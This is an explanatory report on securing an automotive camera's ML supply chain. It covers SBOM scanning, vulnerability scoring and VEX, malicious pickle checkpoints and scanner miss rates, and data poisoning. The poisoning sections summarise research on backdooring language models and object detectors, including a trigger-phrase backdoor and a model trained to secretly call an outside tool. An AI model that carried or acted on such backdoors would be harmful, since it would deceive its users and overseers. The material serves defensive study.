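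*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) reports tests of the generators Syft and Trivy on 2,414 projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. When a project had a lock file, in which a package manager records the exact version of everything it installed, the two generators produced identical lists with every dependency correct. The experiment also used the lock files as the correct answers, so it shows that the generators read lock files correctly, but it cannot reveal components that a lock file omits.

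Results are less even elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. Syft covered 43.78% of the JavaScript dependencies and 100% of the Rust ones, while Trivy covered 32.71% and 83.85%. With no lock file, both produced an empty SBOM, which gives the same scan result as an SBOM whose components have no known vulnerabilities. Reichmann and colleagues observed that one generator, ORT, stopped with an error when an expected file was missing, which is better for a gate. A supplier that uses Syft or Trivy can get a similar effect by listing a few components it knows are in the camera and rejecting any SBOM that lacks one of them.

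For C and C++, generators could handle packages installed with the Conan package manager, although ORT failed those tests because it did not recognize the lock file's name. *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA* (2026) calls SBOM-based detection ineffective for these languages and notes that most tools use code-clone detection instead. Such a tool compares a project's functions with a database of functions from open-source libraries. It can recognize copied code only from projects in its database, and many databases cover only popular projects.

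A carmaker that receives compiled firmware has no source code to search. *RelicBOM* (2026) explains that tools such as Syft and EMBA identify components in compiled files with a separate rule for each product, so they miss any library for which nobody has written a rule. Compiled files also hide fixes. *Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026) describes a vendor that patches an old version of the OpenSSL encryption library without changing the version number, so a scanner reports a flaw that is no longer there. The paper's pipeline assigns each match high confidence if a package manager's records give the exact version, medium if only a standard file name does, and low if the names are only loosely similar.

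Error rates for whole firmware images are harder to find. *UniBOM* reports an experiment on 258 wireless router images in which UniBOM and Syft each led to 4,582 CVE matches, or about 18 per image. These counts do not establish how many of the flaws were real or how many the tools missed. Their agreement is also weak evidence, because UniBOM runs Syft internally.

Many device makers build Linux firmware with the Yocto Project's tools, which compile each component from a recipe and can write an SBOM from the recipes during the build. That should be more accurate than searching the finished image. But if the engineer copied ExecuTorch into the supplier's application, ExecuTorch has no recipe of its own, and the SBOM again omits it. Neither UniBOM's counts nor the results of Zhou and colleagues, who did not test C or C++, give an error rate for a Yocto image.

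### A gate that blocks at 7

A supplier cannot stop a release for every match, so many gates use a severity threshold. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the vulnerability can be exploited over a network and whether the attack requires a user to act, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Suppose the camera's gate blocks a release if any match scores 7 or above.

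| Flaw | Score from CISA | Score in the Python database | Gate at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54949 | 9.8 | 9.8 | Blocks |
| CVE-2025-54951 | 9.8 | 9.8 | Blocks |
| CVE-2025-54952 | 9.8 | 5.9 | Depends on the database |

The last flaw is the integer overflow that the Python database lists as PYSEC-2026-1351. It makes the runtime reserve too little memory for a model and could let an attacker run code. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-54952* (2025) shows CISA's score of 9.8, for a network attack that needs no user action. CIRCL's *ghsa-33r8-vrx9-rmcv* (2025) reproduces GitHub's assessment, which uses a newer version of CVSS and says that the attack is local and requires user action, and that nobody has reported an exploit. OSV shows the same assessment in the Python database, with a score of 5.9.

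Both scores are defensible for a library that runs in many kinds of product, but neither analyst was scoring its use in a camera. There, an attacker would first have to get a hostile model past the firmware signature check, which is harder than CISA's answers suggest. The consequences could also be worse than either score reflects, because the camera's output goes to the brakes.

A new flaw may also have no score yet. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025) dates the 9.8 score to August 12, five days after publication. If the gate treated a missing score as zero, it would have approved a release with this flaw on August 10 and blocked the same release on August 13. A safer gate would use the highest score from any source, block the release if a flaw has no score, and send every flaw in the model loader to an engineer regardless of its score.

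### Reachability and VEX

Many matches are harmless because the product never runs the flawed code. Zhou and colleagues checked by hand all 113 vulnerabilities that two scanners, Grype and Trivy, had reported in 16 of their projects. They confirmed 9. The other 104, or 92%, were false alarms, mostly because the program did not use the vulnerable part of the library. Sixteen projects are a small sample, and the share could be quite different for firmware.

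Reachability analysis tries to remove such alarms automatically. A tool maps which functions call which others, starting from the program's entry points, and checks whether any path leads to the flawed function. Zhou and colleagues report that this pruned 61.9% of the false alarms. They also note that the analysis needs the name of the flawed function, which the main databases often lack in a structured form. For ExecuTorch, the OSV signatures and Snyk's entry provide it.

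Suppliers can share their conclusions in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable claim about one vulnerability in one product. The status is "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation", and "not affected" should come with a reason. A carmaker's scanner can then hide the flaws that do not apply. The table shows how the supplier might triage a scan of the camera. The first two flaws are real and the other three are invented.

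| Flaw | What the engineer finds | VEX status | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54951, model loading | Runs each time the camera starts | Affected | Update the runtime |
| CVE-2025-54949, `et_copy_index` | In the firmware, though the current model never calls it | Affected | Update the runtime |
| TIFF decoder in an image library | The build leaves this decoder out | Not affected: code not present | Check the compiled file, then publish |
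| Encryption library | An engineer has applied the patch to the old version | Fixed | Keep the patch and its test |
| Parser in a diagnostic tool | Unclear whether outside data can reach it | Under investigation | Hold the release |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. The .pte file determines which operations the runtime calls, so an attacker who replaced the file could include `et_copy_index` even though the camera's own model doesn't use it. An engineer who checked only that model could wrongly declare the camera not affected. Automatic tools have trouble here too, because the runtime looks up operations by name in a table while running, and a map of function calls built from the source code may not contain a path from the loader to the function.

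A mistaken "not affected" does more damage than a false alarm, which wastes a few hours of the supplier's time. The wrong VEX statement hides the flaw from the carmaker and everyone else who trusts the supplier, and keeps hiding it on every later scan. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a communication format and does not verify anything. A true statement can also become false. If the supplier's next model used `et_copy_index`, the old statement would still suppress the warning.

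The supplier can limit this risk by tying each statement to the hashes of the firmware and the .pte file, so that the statement lapses when either changes. A second engineer should review every "not affected" statement. The strongest reason is that the vulnerable code is absent, because anyone with the firmware can check that. If the camera does not need an operation, removing it from the build is better than arguing that nobody will call it.

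### More flaws than anyone can analyze

Scanning depends on people who write, score and correct the vulnerability records, and in 2026 they fell behind. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the number of CVEs published that year passed 100,000 by mid-November.

NIST used to try to analyze every CVE in the NVD, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. On April 15, NIST (2026) announced the end of this policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST's Harold Booth as saying, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analyzed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear its backlog.

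eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the three groups of flaws that NIST now prioritizes: those that CISA knows attackers have exploited, those that affect US federal systems, and those in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. The NVD still lists other CVEs, but NIST does not schedule them for immediate analysis. NIST moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also no longer routinely adds its own score to a CVE that the submitting organization has already scored. Anyone can ask NIST by email to analyze a particular CVE.

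An embedded runtime is unlikely to be near the front of this queue. NVD's *CVE-2025-54952 Detail* (2025), last modified in June 2026, still had no assessment from NIST ten months after publication. A supplier whose scanner uses only the NVD should therefore add GitHub's database and OSV, and should not treat a missing list of affected products as evidence that its own product is safe.

US agencies are trying to fix the vulnerability data. In August, NIST asked for public comments on modernizing the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA followed in September with a framework for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

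Better records would not by themselves produce more fixes. If people report flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, the camera's supplier will more often have scanner reports of flaws for which no update exists.

### Flaws without a number

A scanner cannot match a flaw that has no identifier in any database it reads. It is unclear whether the 42 findings of the 2026 ExecuTorch audit have received CVEs. PYSEC-2026-333, PYSEC-2026-336 and PYSEC-2026-1351, which entered the Python database in summer 2026, describe flaws that Meta published in August 2025. They are easy to mistake for the audit's findings because their names carry the year of the database entry. A camera with ExecuTorch 0.7.0 would pass a scan for these three and could still contain most of the flaws the auditors found months later.

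The supplier can treat the audit report as an advisory. For each repaired finding, an engineer looks up the fixing commit and adds it to the supplier's own list. The pipeline then runs the same ancestor test as for a CVE. The two unresolved findings have no fixing commit, so the supplier has to track them by hand as open issues and decide whether the camera can ship with them.

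## Pretrained model files that run code when loaded

The ExecuTorch advisories describe programming mistakes, which developers can fix, but a downloaded checkpoint can do damage without any such mistake. PyTorch normally saves checkpoints with pickle, a Python format whose files can call functions as they load, so an engineer at the camera's supplier may run a stranger's code just by loading a downloaded pedestrian detector.

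### A list of instructions

As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which Python carries out in order. Many instructions create simple values such as numbers and strings. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate models use these calls too. A saved tensor, for example, may consist of the name of a function that rebuilds tensors, followed by the shape and numbers to pass to it. But the format does not limit which functions a file can name, so a file can also call one that runs operating-system commands. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, warns that "PyTorch models are programs".

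Safetensors is a format from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and holds only tensors. A header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. Graph formats such as ONNX and TensorFlow Lite also store the model's structure as a network of operations, such as additions and convolutions. The runtime supplies the code for each operation.

| Format | What happens on loading | Remaining risk |
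|---|---|---|
| Pickle (often .pt, .pth or .bin) | Python follows instructions that can call functions | The file's author can run code on the machine |
| safetensors | A reader copies arrays of numbers | Flaws in the reader; the model's structure needs separate Python code |
| ONNX | A runtime builds a graph of predefined operations | Memory flaws in the runtime; added operations from outside libraries |
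| TensorFlow Lite | A small runtime prepares the operations it was built with | Memory flaws in the runtime; custom operations |

Any of these files can also contain weights with a backdoor.

Trail of Bits, which later audited ExecuTorch, reviewed the safetensors library in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings from two person-weeks of work, none of high severity. For example, the library accepted extra data after the last tensor, which could lead two programs to read the same file as different models. The auditors also found that the tool for converting PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors could run hostile code, because a supplier still has to open a pickle file once to convert it.

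The safety of a model format that stores a computation graph depends on what the graph's operations can do. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) consider code execution unlikely with ONNX because its set of operations is limited. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a graph, but its operations can access files and the network, and its developers call it insecure for untrusted models.

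### The machine at risk

The workstation or build server that opens a pickle checkpoint is exposed before any camera is built, because hostile code in the file runs there with the engineer's permissions. The camera never opens a pickle file, since it runs the exported .pte model, which doesn't need Python. But the hostile code could copy passwords, change the labeled road images or replace the conversion tools, and the supplier would then hash and sign the resulting model.

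Small utilities carry the same risk as training programs. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes a checkpoint-shrinking script that loaded files without PyTorch's restrictions, so a malicious checkpoint could run code with the permissions of whoever ran the script.

Pickle is less common among new models. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable. Engineers also still download older models, and pickle remains common for YOLO, a family of object detectors that a camera supplier might well start from.

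### What the "safe" modes promised

PyTorch's own defense is a loading mode called weights-only, the default since version 2.6. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* explains that this mode blocks imports and allows only a short list of classes and functions, mainly those needed to rebuild plain tensors. The mode has had serious flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one, fixed in version 2.6.0, that let a file run code despite the restriction. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another, fixed in version 2.10.0, that let a hostile checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) lists this second flaw under "pytorch", but engineers install the package as "torch", so a scanner could miss this entry.

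Digregorio and colleagues investigated how far such protections can be trusted. They reviewed the documentation of five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). Only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded files.

They then looked for flaws in two tools meant to load a complete model securely. Keras, a high-level interface to TensorFlow, has a "safe mode" that is supposed to block Python functions stored in the file. Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, advertises "secure persistence" and asks the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object. Both describe models in JSON, a text format for data.

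The team found six flaws, three in each tool, that let a model file run code during loading. JSON cannot run code by itself, but these files named Python functions and classes, and the loaders turned those names into executable code with too few checks. In two cases, the software accepted an older format without applying its usual protection or giving a warning. The developers have since fixed all six flaws. Google's security team told the researchers that it did not treat safe mode as a security boundary and that "models are code".

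Several weeks after the flaws became public, the team also uploaded its six test files to Hugging Face, with the site's permission. The site labeled three "unsafe" and two "safe", and left the sixth unlabeled because one scan never finished. Both "safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported. The site labeled a harmless Keras model with a custom function "unsafe".

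Finally, the team surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models.

| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contact. Still, the same people answered both questions about each framework, and the change for Keras is large. Safe mode allows more than weights-only loading does, yet it reassured people more, perhaps partly because of its name.

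### What scanners check and how much they miss

A typical scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions they would import. It checks these against a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners of this kind and their own tool, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Seconds per file |
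|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (mainly a forbidden list) | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.2 |
| PickleScan (both lists) | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.2 |
| Fickling (permitted list) | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.2 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 |

The rates for missed and flagged files exclude files that a scanner could not process, so a pipeline that let those files through would miss more than the table suggests.

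False alarms are common because harmless and malicious files can import the same function. Hugging Face's scan marked 21 files in the popular new repositories as unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected them all and found nothing malicious; most were fine-tuned YOLO detectors.

DITTO analyzes how the file would use each function and passes the relevant steps to a language model for a verdict. This makes it more accurate, but its results depend heavily on which language model it uses. When the small GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default DeepSeek model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

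Miss rates also depend on the test set. On 84 malicious files, Kellas and colleagues measured miss rates of 10.7% for ModelScan and 47.6% for another tool, ModelTracer. Most of the attacks in these collections were already known, so scanners may do worse against new attacks. Scanners can also have vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Picklescan Bugs Allow Malicious PyTorch Models to Evade Scans and Execute Code* (2025) reports three critical flaws in PickleScan.

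### Watching a model load

Another approach is to open the file on a test machine and watch what it does. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) built a Linux tool for this called RE-MOAT, which they describe in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*.

1. The tool starts the framework and its libraries, so that their own start-up activity is over before monitoring begins.
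2. It has the framework load the model or run it on an input, and marks the start and end of that step.
3. Between the two marks, it intercepts every system call, which is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.
4. It compares each action, including the file path involved, with a list of actions expected for that framework and step. It reports anything else as a violation.

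The lists can be short, with 4 to 21 entries each, because models in the same framework make similar requests and matrix arithmetic makes none. The team derived the lists from 600 models it generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked every entry by hand.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 test attacks without a rule written for any of them. Four came from earlier research on TensorFlow, 23 used eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, and four used a flaw that was not yet public. The team then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. The tool flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious, so there were no false alarms. The miss rate is unknown because the team did not inspect the files that passed. The team had excluded 10,815 files that needed libraries missing from the test machine, and it tested only loading at this scale.

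In a comparison on 334 labeled files, RE-MOAT's miss rate depended on the definition of "malicious". It missed none of the 59 files that its developers considered malicious, but it missed 21 of the 80 (26%) labeled malicious in earlier research. Eighteen of those 21 do little more than print a message, which is harmless. The earlier labels still suit the camera better, because a supplier should reject a detection model that runs any unexplained code.

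On a laptop, the tool's setup took at most about 2.3 seconds, and tracing took about 3.2 seconds on average in the slowest case. The team estimates that an experienced analyst would need one or two working days to add a framework. The team does not claim that RE-MOAT would catch an attacker who tries to evade monitoring.

### Ban pickle, or contain it?

A ban removes the need for a tool that can tell hostile files from harmless ones, but it reduces compatibility. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that weights-only loading would reject. The camera's supplier could have far more trouble, because none of the 51 YOLOv11 models they tested loaded in this mode. Their loader, PickleBall, derives the permitted functions from each library's source code. It blocked every malicious file, but loaded only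 15 of the 51 YOLOv11 models.

Developers tend to switch off restrictions that break working models. The maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, disabled weights-only loading so that their models would still load. Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO versions, added restricted loading in June 2026 but left it off by default. Two releases later, it had to fix restricted loading for several YOLO11 and YOLOv8 variants. According to the *New Release* notes for version 8.4.126, the library falls back to standard loading with PyTorch versions older than 2.6. An engineer using one of those versions could therefore turn on restricted loading without being protected by it.

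Scanning avoids most of these compatibility problems, but it misses some malicious files and flags some harmless ones. Isolation gives stronger protection. If the supplier opens the file on a temporary machine that holds nothing valuable and has no network connection, hostile code can do little except change the weights of the model being converted, which the file's author already controlled. The supplier can therefore ban pickle on every important machine and still use pickle models by converting them in isolation first.

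A converter that never runs the instructions in a model file would be better still. pt-loader parses .pt files under strict limits and writes safetensors, and its documentation uses a YOLO26 checkpoint as an example. The tool is at an early stage, with version numbers starting at 0.1.

### An import rule for the camera's pipeline

1. All outside models enter through one import job, which fetches an exact revision and records its source and hash. Workstations and training machines cannot download models directly.
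2. If the publisher offers safetensors, the job takes that file and no code from the repository. The code for the model's structure comes from a pinned library that the supplier has reviewed.
3. If the publisher offers only pickle, the job scans the file and converts it to safetensors in a new virtual machine with no network, passwords or shared storage, then deletes the machine. It uses weights-only loading with PyTorch 2.10.0 or later. Unrestricted loading needs an engineer's approval and happens only inside that virtual machine.
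4. An alarm, an error, a timeout or an "unsupported format" message stops the import until an engineer has explained it.
5. A separate job checks the safetensors file. The tensors must have the expected names, shapes and number types, no data may follow the last one, and every value must be a finite number. The job then adds the file's hash to an approved list.
6. Training machines load outside models only from that list. They open the supplier's own checkpoints in weights-only mode, since anyone with write access to the storage could replace one. A code check such as Bandit's *B614*, which flags unsafe calls to PyTorch's loading function, runs on every change to the supplier's code.

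Some attacks would still get through. The pinned library runs with the engineer's permissions, so a malicious release that the reviewers missed would bypass the procedure. A flaw in the virtual machine software could let hostile code escape. The recorded hash doesn't protect against an attacker who took over the publisher's account before the import. The rule also doesn't stop a backdoor in the weights, because the altered weights can pass every check in step 5 and the conversion to safetensors preserves them exactly.

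## Training data: poisoning experiments and dataset records

An attacker can use data poisoning to put a backdoor in a model through its training data, without editing the checkpoint. The poisoned data could, for example, cause the camera's detector to ignore any pedestrian who stands next to a certain sticker.

The camera's supplier trains on its own labeled road images, which it controls and can keep records of. It also depends on the data used to train the published checkpoint, but someone else chose that data, and much of it may have come from the open web.

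### Lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, to avoid problems with copyright, privacy and storage. Users download the images from the original sites. If a site's owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the same address, which the list still pairs with the old caption.

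In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much it would cost to control part of ten datasets by buying expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M for a year. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of PubFig, a set of face images from 2010, compared with 0.7% of LAION-400M, from 2021. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

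The team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model then gave a chosen image the team's intended wrong label in 60% of cases. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

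The researchers propose that distributors publish a hash of each image next to its address, so that the download tool can discard any image that does not match. Six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, have since added hashes. The team also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no image hashes. Hashes also only help if users check them. Two face datasets already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

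The check also rejects harmless images that websites have resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to fool it. The camera's supplier can avoid this problem by storing the road images itself and hashing them when they arrive.

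### Data poisoned before anyone hashed it

Suppose a labeling contractor delivers 5,000 images, 250 of them with false labels, and the supplier then hashes the delivery. Every later hash check will pass despite the false labels, because it tests only whether the data has changed since it was hashed.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their defense assumes that the distributor's list is clean and that the hashes date from before any attack. A distributor that adds hashes years later therefore needs the original images. If it downloads the images again, it may hash an attacker's replacement and list it as genuine.

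Their second attack, on Wikipedia, can work even if the malicious text is online only briefly. Many language datasets use Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before the copying reaches an article. Editors may remove it within the hour, but the snapshot keeps it permanently, and checking the snapshot's hash would not reveal it because the hash covers the malicious text too. The team estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody blocked the edits. One proposed defense is to wait before finalizing a snapshot, since editors had reverted about 50% of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. The camera's supplier could likewise hold each new delivery for review before anyone trains on it.

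### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger datasets did not make language models safer from poisoning. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the dataset, which suggested that they would. The study involved the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

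Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

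Souly and colleagues tested only a simple behavior, producing gibberish, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into a product. Harder behaviors may need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs intended to make a language model secretly call an outside tool. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however little clean data there was, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed differed between the two studies. Both studies concern language models, so neither gives a figure for a pedestrian detector.

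### Triggers on a real road

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested triggers that a driver might ignore: a patch of mud and a traffic cone. They used an image generator to add a trigger to 10% of a lane detector's training images. In one version of the attack, the false labels shifted every lane sideways by 60 pixels. On CULane, a dataset of road images, the poisoned model was almost as accurate on clean images as an unpoisoned one (74.2% against 75.0%). When an image contained the mud, the attack succeeded for 74% of lane points.

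The team then photographed real cones on closed roads by day and night. On 100 of these images, the success rate was 57%. Simulated rain, blur and partial obstruction lowered it to between 45% and 49%. The attack required a lot of access, since the attacker had to poison 10% of CULane, about 8,800 images, and know which model the victim would train.

The worst attack on the camera would make it miss a pedestrian. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) studied such disappearance attacks on traffic signs, with a blue square as the trigger. In the simplest attack, the attacker adds the square to some signs in the training images and deletes those signs' labels. In the team's own attack, BadDet+, the attacker also changes the training code so that it penalizes the model for confidently detecting a marked sign. The table gives the share of marked signs that each detector missed,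 for models trained with the square in random positions.

| Detector | Poisoned data only, square added digitally | Poisoned data only, real signs | Poisoned data and training code, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 28% | 15% | 62% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 63% |
| DINO | 87% | 72% | 77% |
| YOLOv5 | 17% | 20% | 69% |

Poisoning more of the data did not make the simple attack reliable without damaging the detector's performance on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is unreliable against object detectors, but it worked well against DINO, and a related attack with poisoned data alone made YOLOv5 report the attacker's chosen class for 81% of real marked signs. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports success rates above 98% for attacks with a single trigger, including one that hides a person. Success depends heavily on the detector, the trigger and the method of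 measurement, so the supplier cannot assume that its own detector is resistant. Changing the training code had a large effect, so the code needs as much protection as the images.

### The odds of finding a poisoned image

Suppose 250 of the supplier's 1,000,000 road images are poisoned, and a reviewer looks at a random sample of n images. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is approximately

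`1 - (1 - 250/1,000,000)^n`

A sample of 1,000 images has a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned image, and a sample of 10,000 has a 92% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 12,000 images. At the lane experiment's 10% poisoning rate, a sample of 100 images would contain about ten poisoned ones.

The reviewer must also recognize the poisoned image, and a cone beside a road does not look suspicious. Liao and colleagues gave 100 poisoned images to Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that interprets images, and asked it to find anything abnormal. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. If a human reviewer recognized 6% of poisoned images, the chance of catching one in a sample of 10,000 would fall from 92% to 14%, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 200,000. Even this estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer's judgments are independent, when someone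 who misses one cone will probably miss others.

Checking the labels works better than looking for triggers. If a second person labels the sample without seeing the original labels, comparing the two sets reveals a lane that is 60 pixels out of place or an unlabelled pedestrian, whatever the trigger is. The comparison also reveals honest mistakes, so the supplier should look for errors that share an annotator, an object in the scene or some other feature.

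Some poisoning attacks do not change the labels. Dunnett and colleagues tested one called Align, which puts triggers in empty background areas of training images so that the detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. On everyday photographs, it hid between 32% and 80% of objects, depending on the detector and on whether the trigger's size varied during training. Relabeling would not reveal this attack, because every label is correct.

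The supplier is more likely to find poisoned images if it knows which delivery to check. Suppose all 250 poisoned images came in one delivery of 5,000, and the supplier learns that the contractor that sent it has had a break-in. A sample of 100 images from that delivery then has a 99% chance of including a poisoned one. To draw that sample, the supplier needs to know which images came from which contractor.

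### What a dataset record contains

The table shows a record for one delivery of road images to the camera's supplier. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Example entry | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Test car 7, Lyon, March 3 to 5, 2026; 5,000 frames | That nobody staged the scenes or altered the frames before delivery |
| Collector | Contractor's name, contract number, account that uploaded the files | That the account's owner was the person using it |
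| Labeler | Three annotator numbers, version 4 of the instructions, rule for settling disagreements | That the labels are correct |
| Transformations | Faces blurred and images resized, with the commit of the script | That the script does nothing else |
| Hashes | One for each image and label file before and after every transformation | That the files were sound when first hashed |
| Approvals | Reviewer's name, date, 500 images relabeled, 3 errors found | That the reviewer did not miss a trigger |

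The details under "labeler" matter because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, a labeled dataset depends on the version of the instructions, the group of annotators and how they settle disagreements. Cesarano and Monperrus also warn that a data vendor can change how it cleans its data without telling customers. The supplier will have no trace of such a change unless it recorded the state of the source at delivery.

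The hashes have to cover both the images and the labels. The distributors of LAION-5B, a later and larger LAION dataset, once published hashes of each address and caption but not of the image, which left the images unprotected. The supplier can list the hash of each image and its label, one image per line, and then hash the whole list to identify the exact version of the dataset. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS manage fixed dataset versions, so developers can record which one they used for a training run.

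### AI bills of materials

A carmaker cannot easily process records that arrive in a different format from every supplier. An AI-BOM puts them into a standard machine-readable form. The two main SBOM standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added entries for models and datasets.

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extended CycloneDX 1.5 with custom fields. These include `modelReference`, which holds the model's hash, and `trainingDataSource`, which names the source datasets and the conditions of access to them. They list no custom field for the labeler or for approvals. The camera's supplier could add its own fields for these, but the carmaker's tools could not interpret them unless the two companies agreed on their meaning.

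Radanliev and colleagues tested automatic generation of these AI-BOMs on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulation of the secure computing environments where researchers analyze sensitive data. Software agents listed the installed packages, monitored which models the program loaded, searched for known vulnerabilities and hashed the results. The team reports that 98.7% of the records and results were the same when repeated, and that automation cut manual oversight by 63%. This is good evidence that a pipeline can produce such records without much human work. But `trainingDataSource` only refers to a dataset and does not prove that the training run read that dataset and no other data. The main test also used XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, so it provides little evidence about a neural network for a camera.

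*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot projects at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the first, the team designed an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) form with ten categories, including training data, testing and deployment. They found that many entries depended on publisher statements that nobody could verify, and that filling in the form by hand took too much work. In the second, they completed the form for Meta's Llama 3.3 models and concluded that a list of components did not capture the security risks. They recommended that each entry state its source and how much confidence it deserves, and that "Undisclosed by publisher" be an acceptable answer.

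The camera's supplier would often need that answer. It can describe its own road images in full but may know almost nothing about the images used to train the published checkpoint. Leaving the entry blank is more useful to the carmaker than copying a sentence from the publisher's website, because the blank shows where extra testing is needed.

In the third pilot, the team replaced most of the descriptions with automatic checks whose results go into the record. They tested these on a compressed language model with 20 billion weights. The software blocked a file in an unsafe format and a file in which the testers had changed one byte. It also looked for signs of poisoning by measuring the probability the model assigned to certain texts. Nathanson and colleagues treat those measurements as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a model is clean. The checks are for language models,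 and a supplier would need different ones for a detector.

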